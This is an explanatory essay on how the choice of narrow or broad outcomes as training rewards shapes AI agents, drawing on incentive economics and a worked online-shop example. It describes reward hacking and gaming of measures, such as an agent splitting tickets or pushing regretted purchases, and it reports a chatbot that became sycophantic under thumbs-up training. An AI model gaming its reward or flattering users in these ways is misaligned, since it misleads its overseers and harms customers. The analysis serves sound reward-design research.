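# Narrow and Broad Outcomes as Training Targets for AI Agents

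## What is the difference between a narrow and a broad outcome?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions to complete a task. Today it is usually a language model with access to tools. For example, an agent might read a customer's email, look up the order, issue a refund and write back. Developers train agents partly by scoring the results of their work and adjusting the model so that the behavior that led to good scores becomes more likely. They therefore have to choose which results to score. A *narrow outcome* is a measured result that depends mostly on the agent's own actions and covers a small part of what the trainer wants, such as whether code passes its tests. A *broad outcome* covers much of what the trainer wants but also depends on many things besides the agent, such as a company's profit or whether a customer is still happy a year later.

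Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, want agents to learn from signals that come from the world. They object to having human raters judge an answer before anyone has seen its consequences, because an agent can't discover a strategy that its raters underrate. The signals they propose include error rates, speed, profit, exam results and economic indicators, a mix of narrow and broad outcomes. The AI researcher Jason Wei focuses more on verification, arguing in the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier it is to verify a solution to a task, the easier it is to train an AI to do the task. Both positions are plausible, and they can lead a trainer to choose quite different rewards.

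### How an agent learns from a result

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. An agent's *policy* is its learned rule for choosing actions. In a language-model agent, the policy is the model, which assigns a probability to each possible next action given everything that has happened so far. Training adjusts those probabilities. The *reward* is the number the agent is trained to increase. An *episode* is one complete attempt at a task, from first action to final score.

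The *horizon* is the number of steps, or the amount of time, between an action and the result that earns the score. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines it slightly differently, as the number of steps a task requires. An advantage of measuring to the scored result is that it shows how much the horizon depends on which result the trainer chooses to score. For example, the same reply to a customer may be two steps from a closed ticket and a year from a renewed subscription.

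*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the older way of applying reinforcement learning to language models as a one-step process in which the model responds to a prompt, the response gets a score, and the episode ends. An agent acts many times, sees only part of its surroundings, and changes them as it goes. Its reward may come after hundreds of actions.

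*Outcome-based reinforcement learning* rewards an agent for results, without scoring the steps that led to them. Scoring the steps or plans instead is called *process supervision*. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) points out that two attempts can earn the same outcome reward for their final answers even though the evidence supports the intermediate steps of only one.

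OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one round of training for a chatbot. The model writes responses to a prompt, the developers' reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. According to *ProCredit* (2026), a common method for training agents is to run several attempts at the same task, give each a single score at the end, and compare the scores within the group.

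Suppose an agent is learning to handle refund requests, and the trainer runs the same request eight times. The attempts differ, because the policy is a set of probabilities. Three end in the correct refund and score 1. Five don't, and score 0. The average is 0.375. In the simplest version, training now makes every action in the three good attempts more likely, with a push proportional to 0.625 (their distance above the average), and makes every action in the five bad attempts less likely, with a push proportional to 0.375. Then the trainer takes another request and does it again, many thousands of times. As a formula, which Zhang and colleagues trace to a 1992 algorithm called REINFORCE:

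change in policy ∝ average over attempts of (R − b) × ∇ log π

Here R is the attempt's reward and b is a baseline, in this case the group's average reward. π is the probability the policy gave to the actions it took, and ∇ log π is the direction to adjust the model to make those actions more likely.

This procedure is crude. If one of the good attempts included a pointless search through the returns policy, training makes that search more likely too. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the agent learns nothing, even if one attempt nearly succeeded. The formula also doesn't account for why a reward was high, so when an attempt scores well because the customer happened to be in a generous mood, training still strengthens its actions. Averaging out this luck can take a very large number of attempts. Working out which agent or action caused a result is called *credit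 assignment*, and its difficulty depends largely on the choice of outcome.

### Four properties under two labels

"Narrow" and "broad" each cover several properties of an outcome, which a trainer would do better to consider separately.

One difference is coverage, or how much of what the trainer wants is included in the measure. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for winning, and never for subgoals such as taking the opponent's pieces. A program rewarded for captures might learn to take pieces and still lose the game. This mismatch between the actions that raise a measure and the actions that raise what the trainer values is called *distortion*. An agent is *reward hacking* when it raises its reward without producing the result the reward was meant to stand for.

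Outcomes also differ in how much of the measure's variation the agent causes. The rest of the variation is *noise*. A shop's profit moves with the season, the price of advertising and what the shop across the street does, and a policy update can't separate these effects from the effects of good work.

Delay is a simpler difference. Results can take anywhere from seconds to years to arrive, and a single outcome can include both fast and slow ones. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online shop in which an agent sees its sales promptly but sees the refunds and bad reviews from those sales later. The agent receives no reward until the end of a simulated year, when its score is the shop's final net assets.

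The last difference is ease of checking. Wei divides this into five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check's result correlates closely with the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. The list is useful, but it includes speed, so it partly overlaps with delay. Wei calls the fourth condition "low noise", but a check can fail it by chance or because it leaves something out, and these problems need different fixes. The list also doesn't cover the choice of task, so a task can meet all five conditions and still be the wrong thing to ask for.

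These properties often travel together, which is why the two labels exist. But they don't have to.

A chess win comes only after dozens of moves, but it is all the trainer wants, and anyone can easily check it. Only the program's play and its opponent's affect the result. The remaining difficulty is deciding which of the program's moves deserve credit for the win. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists the delay among the known obstacles, because an action's influence seems weak when its reward comes much later.

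A user's thumbs-up arrives at once and is easy to count, but it depends on the user's judgement, and people like to be agreed with. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Calling a thumbs-up narrow or broad doesn't help much, because it is as quick as a passed test but may reflect more of what the user cares about, and it depends on someone the agent can influence.

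An outcome can also be broad without being noisy. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *E-Commerce Bench*, also have agents run online stores for a simulated year and use year-end assets as the main score, which is about as broad as a business measure gets. But they removed chance from the market. Customers follow a fixed demand formula and suppliers bargain by fixed rules, so differences in final assets come from the agent's decisions. Shi and colleagues kept chance in their simulator, which draws a hidden fate for each order. One of their set-ups, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max model in an agent framework called Hermes, earned the highest average of any AI system they tested, but the standard deviation across its runs was 55% of that average. There were only three runs, and some of the spread must come from the model's own varying choices. The same sort of measure can therefore be noisier in one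 environment than in another, and trainers can't remove the randomness from a real market.

A broad measure doesn't cover everything either. The final score in MerchantBench adds up cash, the security deposit, funds in transit and money owed to the shop, but leaves out the shop's rating. Damage to the shop's reputation in the last weeks of the year therefore lowers the score by little more than the fines. In E-Commerce Bench, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol turned ¥100,000 into about ¥1.43 million, the best result of 18 models, but ranked 16th at avoiding fraudulent suppliers. Training on total assets alone would reinforce its careless purchasing along with its excellent salesmanship.

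### An agent that runs a shop

A small online shop is a good, realistic test case. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of real businesses, told Fortune (2026) that agents now hire staff and manage supply chains with no human making the decisions. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an earlier, simpler experiment in which a version of the company's Claude model ran a shop in the office lunchroom. Anthropic gave it a second AI agent as a manager, which could set targets such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sale at a loss. Discounts then fell by about 80%, so the shop had improved by that measure. But the manager also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits, which gave up all the revenue from those sales. Anthropic gave the targets as instructions and did not train the models on them, but in either case the number of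 discounts would not show how much money the shop made.

A hypothetical shop uses an agent to answer customers' questions, recommend products, occasionally offer discounts and arrange replacements when something breaks. Many orders come through the website without involving the agent. The owner wants the shop to be profitable and stay that way, and can think of four rewards for the agent.

| Reward | What it covers | How much the agent causes | When it arrives | How to check it |
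|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets closed | Little: a closed ticket may belong to an unhappy customer | Most of it, though the number of questions varies | Same day | Count them |
| Margin on the orders it handled | A good share of the month's gain | A fair amount | Within the month, apart from late returns | Order records, plus a rule for which orders count |
| Customers kept after a year | Much of the shop's future | Some; products, prices and rivals matter too | A year later | Easy to count, once the owner defines "kept" |
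| Total monthly profit | All of the month's gain, but not later months | Very little | End of the month | The shop's accounts |

Total profit is the noisiest of the four outcomes, but the owner can see it eleven months before the customer count. Keeping customers matters a great deal and is easy to verify, but the owner has to wait a year to verify it.

Suppose training could find a policy that adds $200 to the shop's monthly profit. Monthly profit has a standard deviation of $4,000, so a typical month lands about that far from the average, for reasons like holidays, advertising costs and a late shipment. Margin on handled orders includes $150 of the $200 gain, and its standard deviation is only $400. The other $50 comes from outside those orders, such as from a customer who gets an honest answer from the agent and comes back a week later to buy through the website.

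The improvement is one twentieth of a standard deviation when measured by profit and three eighths when measured by margin, so using margin makes it seven and a half times as large relative to the noise. Margin leaves out a quarter of the improvement's value, which is a good trade in this case. But the $150 describes a single change of policy, and training searches over a great many. Some of them would raise the margin on handled orders without helping the shop, or while harming it. For example, the agent could talk customers into expensive products that they later regret, or get involved in orders that would have gone through anyway. Total profit has weak points too, since an agent could raise it this month by misleading customers who won't be back.

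The owner needs to know which of these rewards the agent can learn from in a reasonable number of months, and which is hardest to increase without helping the shop. If those are different rewards, the owner also needs a way to choose between them or combine them.

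## What does the economics of incentives say about the choice?

Economists studied the shop owner's problem for decades before an AI agent could run a shop. In their version, an employer who can't watch everything a human worker does has to decide which measured results to pay for. (Economists call the worker "the agent", but here "agent" still means an AI system.) Their models treat noise and distortion as separate problems, so an employer can ask how much of one is worth accepting to avoid the other.

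### Why noise weakens a bonus

*Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) sets out the standard model of a worker with a single task. The worker chooses an amount of effort, a, which produces output y = a + ε, where ε is luck with mean zero and variance σ². The employer sees the output but not the effort, so it pays a salary plus a share b of the output. (This b is a bonus rate, not the baseline in the training formula.) Effort costs the worker c(a), and the cost of each extra unit rises at the rate c''. The worker's dislike of risk is r.

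A worker who keeps a share b of each extra dollar of output will work until one more unit of effort costs b. A larger share therefore produces more effort, but it also makes the worker's pay swing with luck. A risk-averse worker accepts those swings only in return for extra pay, which in this model comes to ½rb²σ². Economists call this a risk premium. The best share is the one at which a slightly larger bonus would add as much to the risk premium as it gained through extra effort:

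b* = 1 / (1 + rσ²c'')

If luck plays no part (σ² = 0), or the worker doesn't mind it (r = 0), the best share is 1. The worker then keeps every extra dollar, and the employer profits by paying a lower salary. With c'' = 1 and rσ² = 1, the best share falls to a half, and with rσ² = 9 it falls to a tenth. A human assistant who kept all of the hypothetical shop's monthly profit would see their pay swing by about $4,000 in a typical month, and most would want substantially more pay to accept that risk.

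The formula explains why noise is costly, but it doesn't predict employers' behavior very well. It implies that firms in riskier businesses should tie pay less closely to results. Prendergast, in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002), reviewed research on executives, sharecroppers and franchises and found little support for this.

A bigger limitation is that the model's y includes everything the employer cares about except the wage bill, so the only possible flaw in y is noise. Gibbons writes of his "continuing embarrassment" that the model can't even express the title of a 1975 article by Steven Kerr, "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B".

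### When a measure rewards the wrong actions

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who has several tasks. Its opening example is a dispute about paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents, who preferred a fixed wage, expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

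Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that opponents of tying teachers' pay to test scores could be right even if the tests are accurate and teachers respond strongly to money. A teacher has limited attention, so a bonus for one task pulls attention away from the others. The harder those other tasks are to measure, the smaller the bonus for the measurable task should be, and in some cases the best bonus is zero. Around the same time, George Baker developed a related model in which imperfect measures lead workers to misdirect their effort.

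Gibbons gives a version short enough to work through by hand. The worker chooses amounts a₁ and a₂ of two kinds of action. The vector f = (f₁, f₂) lists how much a unit of each action adds to value, and g = (g₁, g₂) lists how much it adds to the measure. Leaving out the noise, the value is y = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ and the measure is p = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂.

The employer pays b for each unit of p. If effort costs the worker ½(a₁² + a₂²), the worker chooses a₁ = bg₁ and a₂ = bg₂. Each action gets effort in proportion to what it does for the measure, and f doesn't enter into it. The employer's best bonus rate is then:

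b* = (|f| / |g|) cos θ

The lengths of the two vectors are |f| and |g|, and θ is the angle between them. The ratio of the lengths mostly reflects the choice of units. If the shop awarded 100 points per ticket instead of counting tickets, it should pay a hundredth as much per point and change nothing else. The cosine of θ matters more. It is 1 when the measure and the value depend on the same mix of actions, and 0 when raising the measure does nothing for value. At the best bonus rate, the gain left after paying for effort is ½|f|² cos² θ, so an employer can't make up for a low cosine by adjusting the bonus.

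In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker (2002) describes any performance measure by two numbers, distortion and risk, and argues that many problems in designing pay are essentially trade-offs between the two.

Choosing the measure that correlates best with value can create bad incentives, as Gibbons explains, drawing on Baker's work. A division's earnings and its company's share price may correlate strongly because both rise and fall with the business cycle, which the division's manager doesn't control. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, so a manager paid on earnings has no reason to do anything whose benefits come later.

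The same thing can happen in the shop. Tickets closed probably track profit quite well because both go up in December, but that is no reason to think that closing tickets faster would raise profit. A weak correlation can also mislead. Margin on the agent's orders varies only a tenth as much as total profit, so if it varies independently of the rest of the shop's profit, its correlation with total profit is only 0.1. Yet it included three quarters of the improvement in the earlier example.

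Gibbons concludes that "alignment is more important than noise". This is too strong as a general rule, because which matters more depends on how much of each there is. An example with invented numbers shows when each matters more.

Suppose a shop assistant can answer customers' questions and check that a product will suit the buyer. The two tasks are equally valuable, so f = (1, 1), and effort costs ½|a|² as before. If the owner could dictate the work, the best plan would be one unit of effort on each task. That produces a value of 2 at a cost of 1, for a surplus of 1.

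The owner can pay on a narrow measure that counts answered questions without noise, so g = (1, 0). The best bonus rate is then 1. The assistant answers one unit of questions and never checks whether a product is suitable. The value is 1 and the cost is 0.5, so the surplus is 0.5.

The owner can instead pay on y itself, which is noisy. Let k = rσ², where r is the assistant's aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the noise. At a bonus rate of b, the assistant does b units of each task, which produces a value of 2b, an effort cost of b² and a risk premium of ½kb². The surplus is largest when b = 2/(2 + k), where it also equals 2/(2 + k). The broad measure therefore gives a larger surplus than the narrow one when k is below 2.

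Now suppose the assistant has a third option, splitting one question into several tickets. This takes effort and raises the count but is useless to the shop. The vectors become f = (1, 1, 0) and g = (1, 0, 1). The owner does best by halving the bonus rate, and the assistant then spends half a unit of effort each on answering questions and splitting tickets. The surplus from the narrow measure drops to 0.25, and the broad measure now yields more at any k below 6.

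| k (noise × dislike of risk) | Surplus, paying on value | Surplus, narrow measure | Surplus, narrow measure with ticket-splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

If the third action did as much harm as answering questions did good, no bonus on the narrow measure would benefit the owner, and a flat wage would be best. So to judge a narrow measure, an owner has to know the useless and harmful ways to raise it as well as the useful work it covers.

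Sometimes workers have few ways to raise a measure without doing the work it is meant to reward. Gibbons mentions a firm that fitted car windshields, where output rose after the firm began paying by the piece, partly because people worked harder and partly because the new pay attracted and kept faster workers. But Sears paid its repair-shop mechanics according to the profit on repairs customers authorized, and the mechanics misled customers into authorizing repairs they didn't need. Sears dropped the plan in 1992.

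### Job-training centers and the 90-day window

From 1982 the US government paid for job training through more than 620 local centers, which could largely choose whom to enroll and how to train them. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, describe how the Department of Labor tried to steer these centers with performance measures, giving somewhat larger budgets to those that did well.

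The goal was to raise trainees' lifetime earnings above what they would have earned without the training. What they would have earned without it is very hard to observe. An experiment that estimated this for just 16 of the centers took seven years and, by one estimate, cost more than $21 million. The department therefore used quicker measures, and the most important early one was the share of trainees who had a job on the day the center officially closed their case.

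Centers could choose that day. Under an earlier program, some had kept cases open for two or three years after last seeing the trainee, apparently to avoid recording a failure. The department responded by requiring centers to close a case after 90 days without training. Courty and Marschke found that centers then used the 90 days in the way that would maximize their scores. On average, they closed the cases of employed trainees at once, closed others on the day the trainee found a job, and kept the rest open until day 90.

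Courty and Marschke report in a later chapter on measuring government performance that the timing raised the recorded employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3% without more or better training.

They separate *accounting manipulation*, which only raises a measure, from *gaming*, which also wastes resources or does harm. An employer who knows about accounting manipulation can mark the scores down and lose nothing. Here the strategic timing seems to have done real harm, since the centers that did the most of it had the smallest gains in trainees' earnings. That could just mean that badly run centers also manipulate their figures. But people who trained in June, when the centers were busy managing their year-end numbers, also gained less, and bad management can't easily explain a difference between months.

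The year-end behavior arose because each center earned an award if its rate for the year passed a set standard, then started from zero the next year. Centers far above or far below the standard tended to close their unemployed cases early, because doing so could no longer change that year's result. Centers just above the standard had reason to hold these cases over to the next year. Gibbons points out more generally that any such threshold makes a worker's incentives depend on the score so far. Many rewards for AI agents also depend on a threshold, such as whether every test passes.

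In 1990 the department began measuring employment three months after a case closed. Nine of the eleven administrators who answered Courty and Marschke's questions about the change said their staff had begun keeping track of trainees through those three months. Some centers offered help with childcare or transport, and staff pressed employers to keep trainees on until the measurement date. Every administrator said the contact stopped after the third month.

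The department also abolished a measure of cost per job found because officials believed it discouraged longer and better courses. Centers then offered more classroom vocational training, but this type of training raised earnings least, and the program's effect on earnings fell. The cost measure had been better aligned with the goal than the officials thought.

Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, found that the program's short-run measures had only a weak relationship to its long-run effects, and sometimes a perverse one. They also found that one much-feared distortion, in which centers enroll the people most likely to find work anyway, made little difference to the program's efficiency. This second finding is a reason to check how much harm a distortion does before replacing the measure that causes it.

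Courty and Marschke's most useful idea for a trainer is their test for whether workers are distorting a measure. If they are, its correlation with the real goal should fall once the employer starts rewarding it. Courty and Marschke found some evidence of this when the three-month measures were introduced. A trainer who checks that a measure tracks value before training starts therefore can't assume it will still do so once the agent is rewarded for it.

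### A bonus for 35,000 people

Continental Airlines rewarded employees for the company's overall performance rather than for what they individually controlled. In 1994 it had the worst average punctuality ranking of the ten airlines in the government's monthly tables. In February 1995 it promised every hourly employee $65 for each month in which the company finished in the top five for punctuality.

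By the usual logic, the bonus shouldn't have worked. If each of the 35,000 hourly employees had an equal influence on whether the company earned it, each would gain about a fifth of a cent from their own effort, so it would make sense to let the others do the work. The ranking also depended on the weather and the performance of nine rival airlines.

Yet Knez and Simester (2001), in *Firm-Wide Incentives and Mutual Monitoring at Continental Airlines*, concluded that the bonus did improve performance. Continental had also put more time between flights and replaced or moved the senior manager at every airport, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have been weak evidence. Instead, as an earlier version of the paper (2000) describes, they compared the change at airports where the workers were eligible for the bonus with the change at airports where they weren't. They attribute the improvement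 to employees working in small autonomous groups and keeping an eye on each other.

The bonus also led to some gaming. The government counted a flight as late if it arrived 15 or more minutes behind schedule. In *Quality Disclosure and Gaming*, Forbes, Lederman and Tombe (2011) estimated at touchdown how late each flight would be, then looked at how long it took to reach the gate. During the first three years of the bonus, Continental flights with expected delays of 15 to 16 minutes taxied in about 13% faster than those with expected delays of under 10 minutes. They also taxied in faster than flights with much longer expected delays, whose passengers presumably had more reason to hurry. The difference came partly from faster taxiing and partly from misreporting.

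Airlines without a bonus showed no such pattern, although the public rankings gave them a reason to game the cutoff too. Three airlines that later offered bonuses only for finishing first or second among 17 or more carriers, which they almost never did, didn't show it either. Continental's staff had earned their bonus in 10 of the first 12 months. People seem to respond to a distant group result, for better and worse, when they have a realistic chance of achieving it.

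Continental's measure was broad only in the sense that no single employee had much influence over it. It covered only punctuality, judged by whether a flight was less than 15 minutes late. The study is good evidence that workers can respond to a result that each of them barely affects, but much weaker evidence on whether a measure with wider coverage, such as profit, would have been harder to game.

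### Does any of this apply to AI agents?

The legal scholar Noam Kolt doubts that the economics of incentives applies very well to AI agents. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) argues that pay schemes work by harnessing a worker's self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack. Kolt quotes Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey's remark that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize", whether or not it is money. Giving an agent its own financial interests could make matters worse by creating a conflict with the people it works for. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, and a better motive would not stop a customer-service agent from misstating company policy in an unfamiliar situation.

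This is a good objection to offering a finished agent a bonus. It has less force against using the theory to choose a training reward, because a training reward isn't an offer. Training strengthens high-scoring actions whether or not the agent wants the reward, or represents it in any way. What carries over from the multitask model is the relationship between the measure and the behavior, in which each action grows according to what it does for the measure. Lemley and Casey's remark, if anything, makes the choice of measure more important. (Whether a trained agent ends up pursuing the reward itself is a separate matter.)

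The point about competence is partly right, but agents also become competent through training on results. If the shop owner rewards only closed tickets, a reply that closes the ticket earns the same score whether it states the returns policy correctly or not. The agent then gets no practice at being accurate, and its mistakes look like incompetence even though the distorted measure produced them.

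Other parts of the theory need more adjustment. An employer with a distorted measure can pay only a small bonus on it. A trainer who halves every reward makes each update smaller but doesn't change which policy scores highest, so enough training will still move the agent toward that policy. The trainer can get something like the effect of a small bonus by stopping early or penalizing the agent for moving far from the model it started as. The equivalent of a fixed wage is not training on the outcome at all. This can be sensible because a language model, like a salaried teacher, often does a decent job without being rewarded for results.

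Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice on dividing up work transfers more easily. They recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with strong incentives only in the first. The shop could train one agent hard on processing refunds, which the owner can check against the order records, and leave recommendations to a second agent with a weaker reward. Restrictions can also replace incentives, so the owner could prevent the agent from splitting tickets. An employer can also weight several measures together.

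These models also assume that the worker understands from the start how each action affects the measure, an assumption Courty and Marschke state explicitly. An agent in training, however, can only strengthen actions it has tried. A narrow reward may therefore look well aligned for a long time, until the agent happens to try the equivalent of ticket-splitting. The training centers also took time to learn their tricks, and the department kept revising its measures as it discovered them.

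The same difference changes how much noise matters. Standard reinforcement learning pushes up the average reward regardless of the spread, so a policy trained this way has no aversion to risk. With r = 0, the single-task formula gives a best bonus rate of 1 no matter how noisy the outcome is. This result doesn't justify training on total profit without worrying about noise, because the formula assumes that the worker already knows what raises profit. The agent has to learn this from its scores, and noise makes that harder. Continental's employees didn't need months of bonus payments to work out that getting planes to the gate faster would help, and they could see which of their colleagues weren't trying. A single score at the end of an episode contains neither kind of information.

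Noise means that an AI agent needs more training data, rather than the risk premium a human worker would need. The part of the theory about distortion still applies, because Gibbons's multitask worker is indifferent to risk, and Holmstrom and Milgrom say that their analysis doesn't depend on risk aversion either.

The balance between the two problems does change, however, because a worker's dislike of risk is more or less fixed, while a trainer can reduce noise by collecting more attempts. Averaging over n independent attempts divides the variance by n. Suppose k in the invented example stands, loosely, for the noise that remains after averaging. At k = 12, the broad outcome does worse than the narrow measure even when the assistant can split tickets. With a little over twice as many attempts, k falls below 6 and the broad outcome does better. More attempts don't improve the narrow measure,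 which stays at 0.25.

This favors broad outcomes wherever attempts are cheap, as they are in a simulator. A real shop produces twelve monthly profit figures a year.

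## How much harder is it to learn from a broad outcome?

Twelve profit figures a year aren't much to learn from. Outside noise, a single score for many actions, and delay also make a broad outcome harder to learn from, and each does a different kind of harm and needs a different remedy.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) includes a small test that has all of them. An agent makes 100 choices in a row, and an early one puts it on either a "skill" branch or a "luck" branch. On the skill branch, the last choice determines whether the agent gets a reward of 1 or nothing. On the luck branch, a coin flip determines almost immediately whether the agent gets about the same reward, whatever it does. Playing the skill branch well yields twice as much on average, but learning methods that can't carry credit back over so many steps end up choosing the luck branch. Adding random noise with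 a standard deviation three times the size of the reward made every method worse except one designed to cancel the noise.

### What outside noise does to training

In the training formula given earlier, each attempt contributes one estimate of how to change the policy. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, write that estimate as:

g = (R − b) × S, where S = s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T

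R and b are the reward and the baseline, as before. T is the number of actions, and sₜ is the adjustment that would make action t more likely. Now split the reward into Q, which depends on what the agent did, and ε, which is luck:

g = (Q − b) × S + ε × S

The extra term, ε × S, averages out to zero if the luck is independent of the agent's choices, so the noise doesn't change the average direction of training. Suppose the policy is equally likely to offer a discount or not. The adjustment that makes a discount more likely is then the exact opposite of the one that makes it less likely. A busy December reinforces whichever choice the agent made, and over many attempts these adjustments cancel out.

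If ε has mean zero and variance σ², it does increase the variance of each estimate, by σ² × E‖S‖², where ‖S‖ is the length of S. This increase grows with the number of actions, because S has one random term for each. All else equal, the same noisy profit figure adds twice as much variance to an estimate from an episode of 200 actions as to one from an episode of 100.

Many trainers also divide each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, which changes the result slightly. Noise then makes the average update smaller as well as less reliable. If the agent trains on several kinds of task, the noisy ones also have less influence on its training.

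Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied how noise affects this kind of training when the reward is pass or fail. They summarize a checker by one number, J, the share of good answers it passes minus the share of bad answers it passes. A perfect checker has J = 1 and a coin flip has J = 0. In their mathematical model, any J above zero eventually leads the agent to good answers, and noise only changes how long this takes. When J is below zero, training makes the agent steadily worse. They found the same boundary when they trained a small language model to write Python and deliberately corrupted its rewards.

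Suppose the shop owner rewards the agent for each month in which profit exceeds a threshold halfway between the average profits of the current policy and a policy that earns $200 more. The better policy exceeds the threshold in 51% of months and the current one in 49%, so J is only 0.02. If the reward is based on margin on handled orders instead, J is about 0.15. Both values are positive, so in this model the agent would learn the better policy from either reward.

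But the model assumes that the checker's mistakes fall on bad answers at random. A checker that wrongly passes a random 5% of bad answers slows learning down. If that 5% consists of every answer that uses a particular trick, the same error rate can distort what the agent learns, because the trick will score at least as well as a good answer and the agent can learn to use it.

Very high variance can make training collapse as well as slow it down. Li and colleagues report that language models often improve for hundreds of steps, then collapse after a sudden surge in the size of the updates, and they trace these surges to variance. They address this with a baseline that changes over the course of an attempt. With it, training on groups of 4 attempts worked as well as training on groups of 32 had before. Better methods can therefore reduce some of the harm from noise, although these experiments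 used reasoning tasks, where the rewards are much less noisy than a shop's profit.

### How many months would the shop need?

The owner could run the current policy in some shops and the improved one in others, then compare the averages. A common standard for such tests is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of finding one that isn't there. The number of shop-months needed for each policy is then:

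n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the monthly result and δ is the improvement. For total profit, σ is $4,000 and δ is $200, so the owner needs about 6,280 shop-months per policy, which is more than 500 years for a single shop. For margin on handled orders, σ is $400 and δ is $150, so the owner needs about 112 shop-months per policy. With 224 similar shops, 112 on each policy, the test would take a month. The amount of data needed is proportional to the square of σ/δ. That ratio is 7.5 times larger for profit than for margin, so profit requires about 56 times as much data.

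Measuring profit by the year instead of the month doesn't reduce the amount of data the owner needs. If months are independent, the improvement is 12 times as large over a year and the noise is about 3.5 times as large, so the owner needs about 523 shop-years, which is the same 6,280 shop-months.

Training can work without this much confidence in each update. If the owner compared one month under each policy and kept the one with the higher result, they would choose the better policy about 51% of the time using profit and about 60% using margin. Enough small updates that are right slightly more often than wrong can still add up to a good policy. But training on profit still needs 56 times as many attempts as training on margin for an equally accurate update.

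Advertisers have a similar problem. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analyzed 25 field experiments by large American retailers and brokerages. The standard deviation of an individual customer's spending was commonly ten times the average. Although most of the experiments reached millions of customers, the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a typical experiment couldn't distinguish an excellent campaign from a waste of money. In a 2013 draft, Lewis and Rao calculated that an informative experiment would typically need more than ten million person-weeks of data. An agent that learns from sales would face the same volatility, and it would have to evaluate many changes instead of one campaign.

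*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that more compute or data can overcome variance (noise) but not bias (distortion). If a policy raised measured margin by $150 just by getting the agent involved in orders that would have gone through anyway, the same 112 shop-months would be enough to detect the increase, and a million would only make the owner more confident in a policy that earns the shop nothing. This is a good argument for broad outcomes in the long run, but the shop may need 500 years to collect enough data.

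### One score for many actions

A single score would be hard to learn from even if nothing outside the agent affected it. Suppose the agent sends 40 messages during an episode and receives one score at the end. The other 39 messages add noise to the score as a measure of the third. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent's later actions, along with external factors, as part of the "luck" that credit assignment has to separate from skill. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) warns that in language agents the variance of the final result after a given action can grow exponentially with the horizon. Exponential growth is a worst case, but it shows why longer tasks can be harder to learn from even when the scoring is perfect.

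Trainers could avoid this by scoring every step, but that is expensive. Two theoretical papers, which share three authors, compare how much data an agent needs with and without step-by-step scoring.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) considers a trainer who already has a set of recorded attempts, each with only a total score. The trainer fits a model that assigns a reward to every step so that the rewards add up to the total, then trains on those estimated rewards. In a single attempt, the model could give too much credit to the early steps and too little to the later ones without changing the total. But many attempts pass through the same situation after different beginnings and go on to different endings, and errors that cancel out for one combination of beginning and ending won't cancel for the others.

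They prove that the error in the estimated value of a policy is, leaving out a logarithmic term, at most proportional to:

H^1.5 × √(C/n)

Here n is the number of recorded attempts and H is the number of steps in each. C measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in some situation and how often the recorded attempts did. To keep the error fixed, n must grow in proportion to C × H³. This is polynomial in H, and in that sense outcome supervision is no harder than process supervision.

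The theorem is impressive because it only requires the recorded attempts to cover individual steps, which is often much easier than covering whole sequences of steps. Suppose an agent makes 20 choices between two options, and the recorded attempts chose at random. If the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices, every option appears in half of the attempts and C is only 2. But any particular sequence of 20 choices appears in about one attempt in a million.

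A language model's situation, however, usually includes the whole conversation so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when each token (a word or piece of a word) counts as an action, covering every situation means covering every sequence. Their result is therefore more reassuring for a robot, or for an agent whose situation fits in a short summary, than for a language model that reads the whole history before each action.

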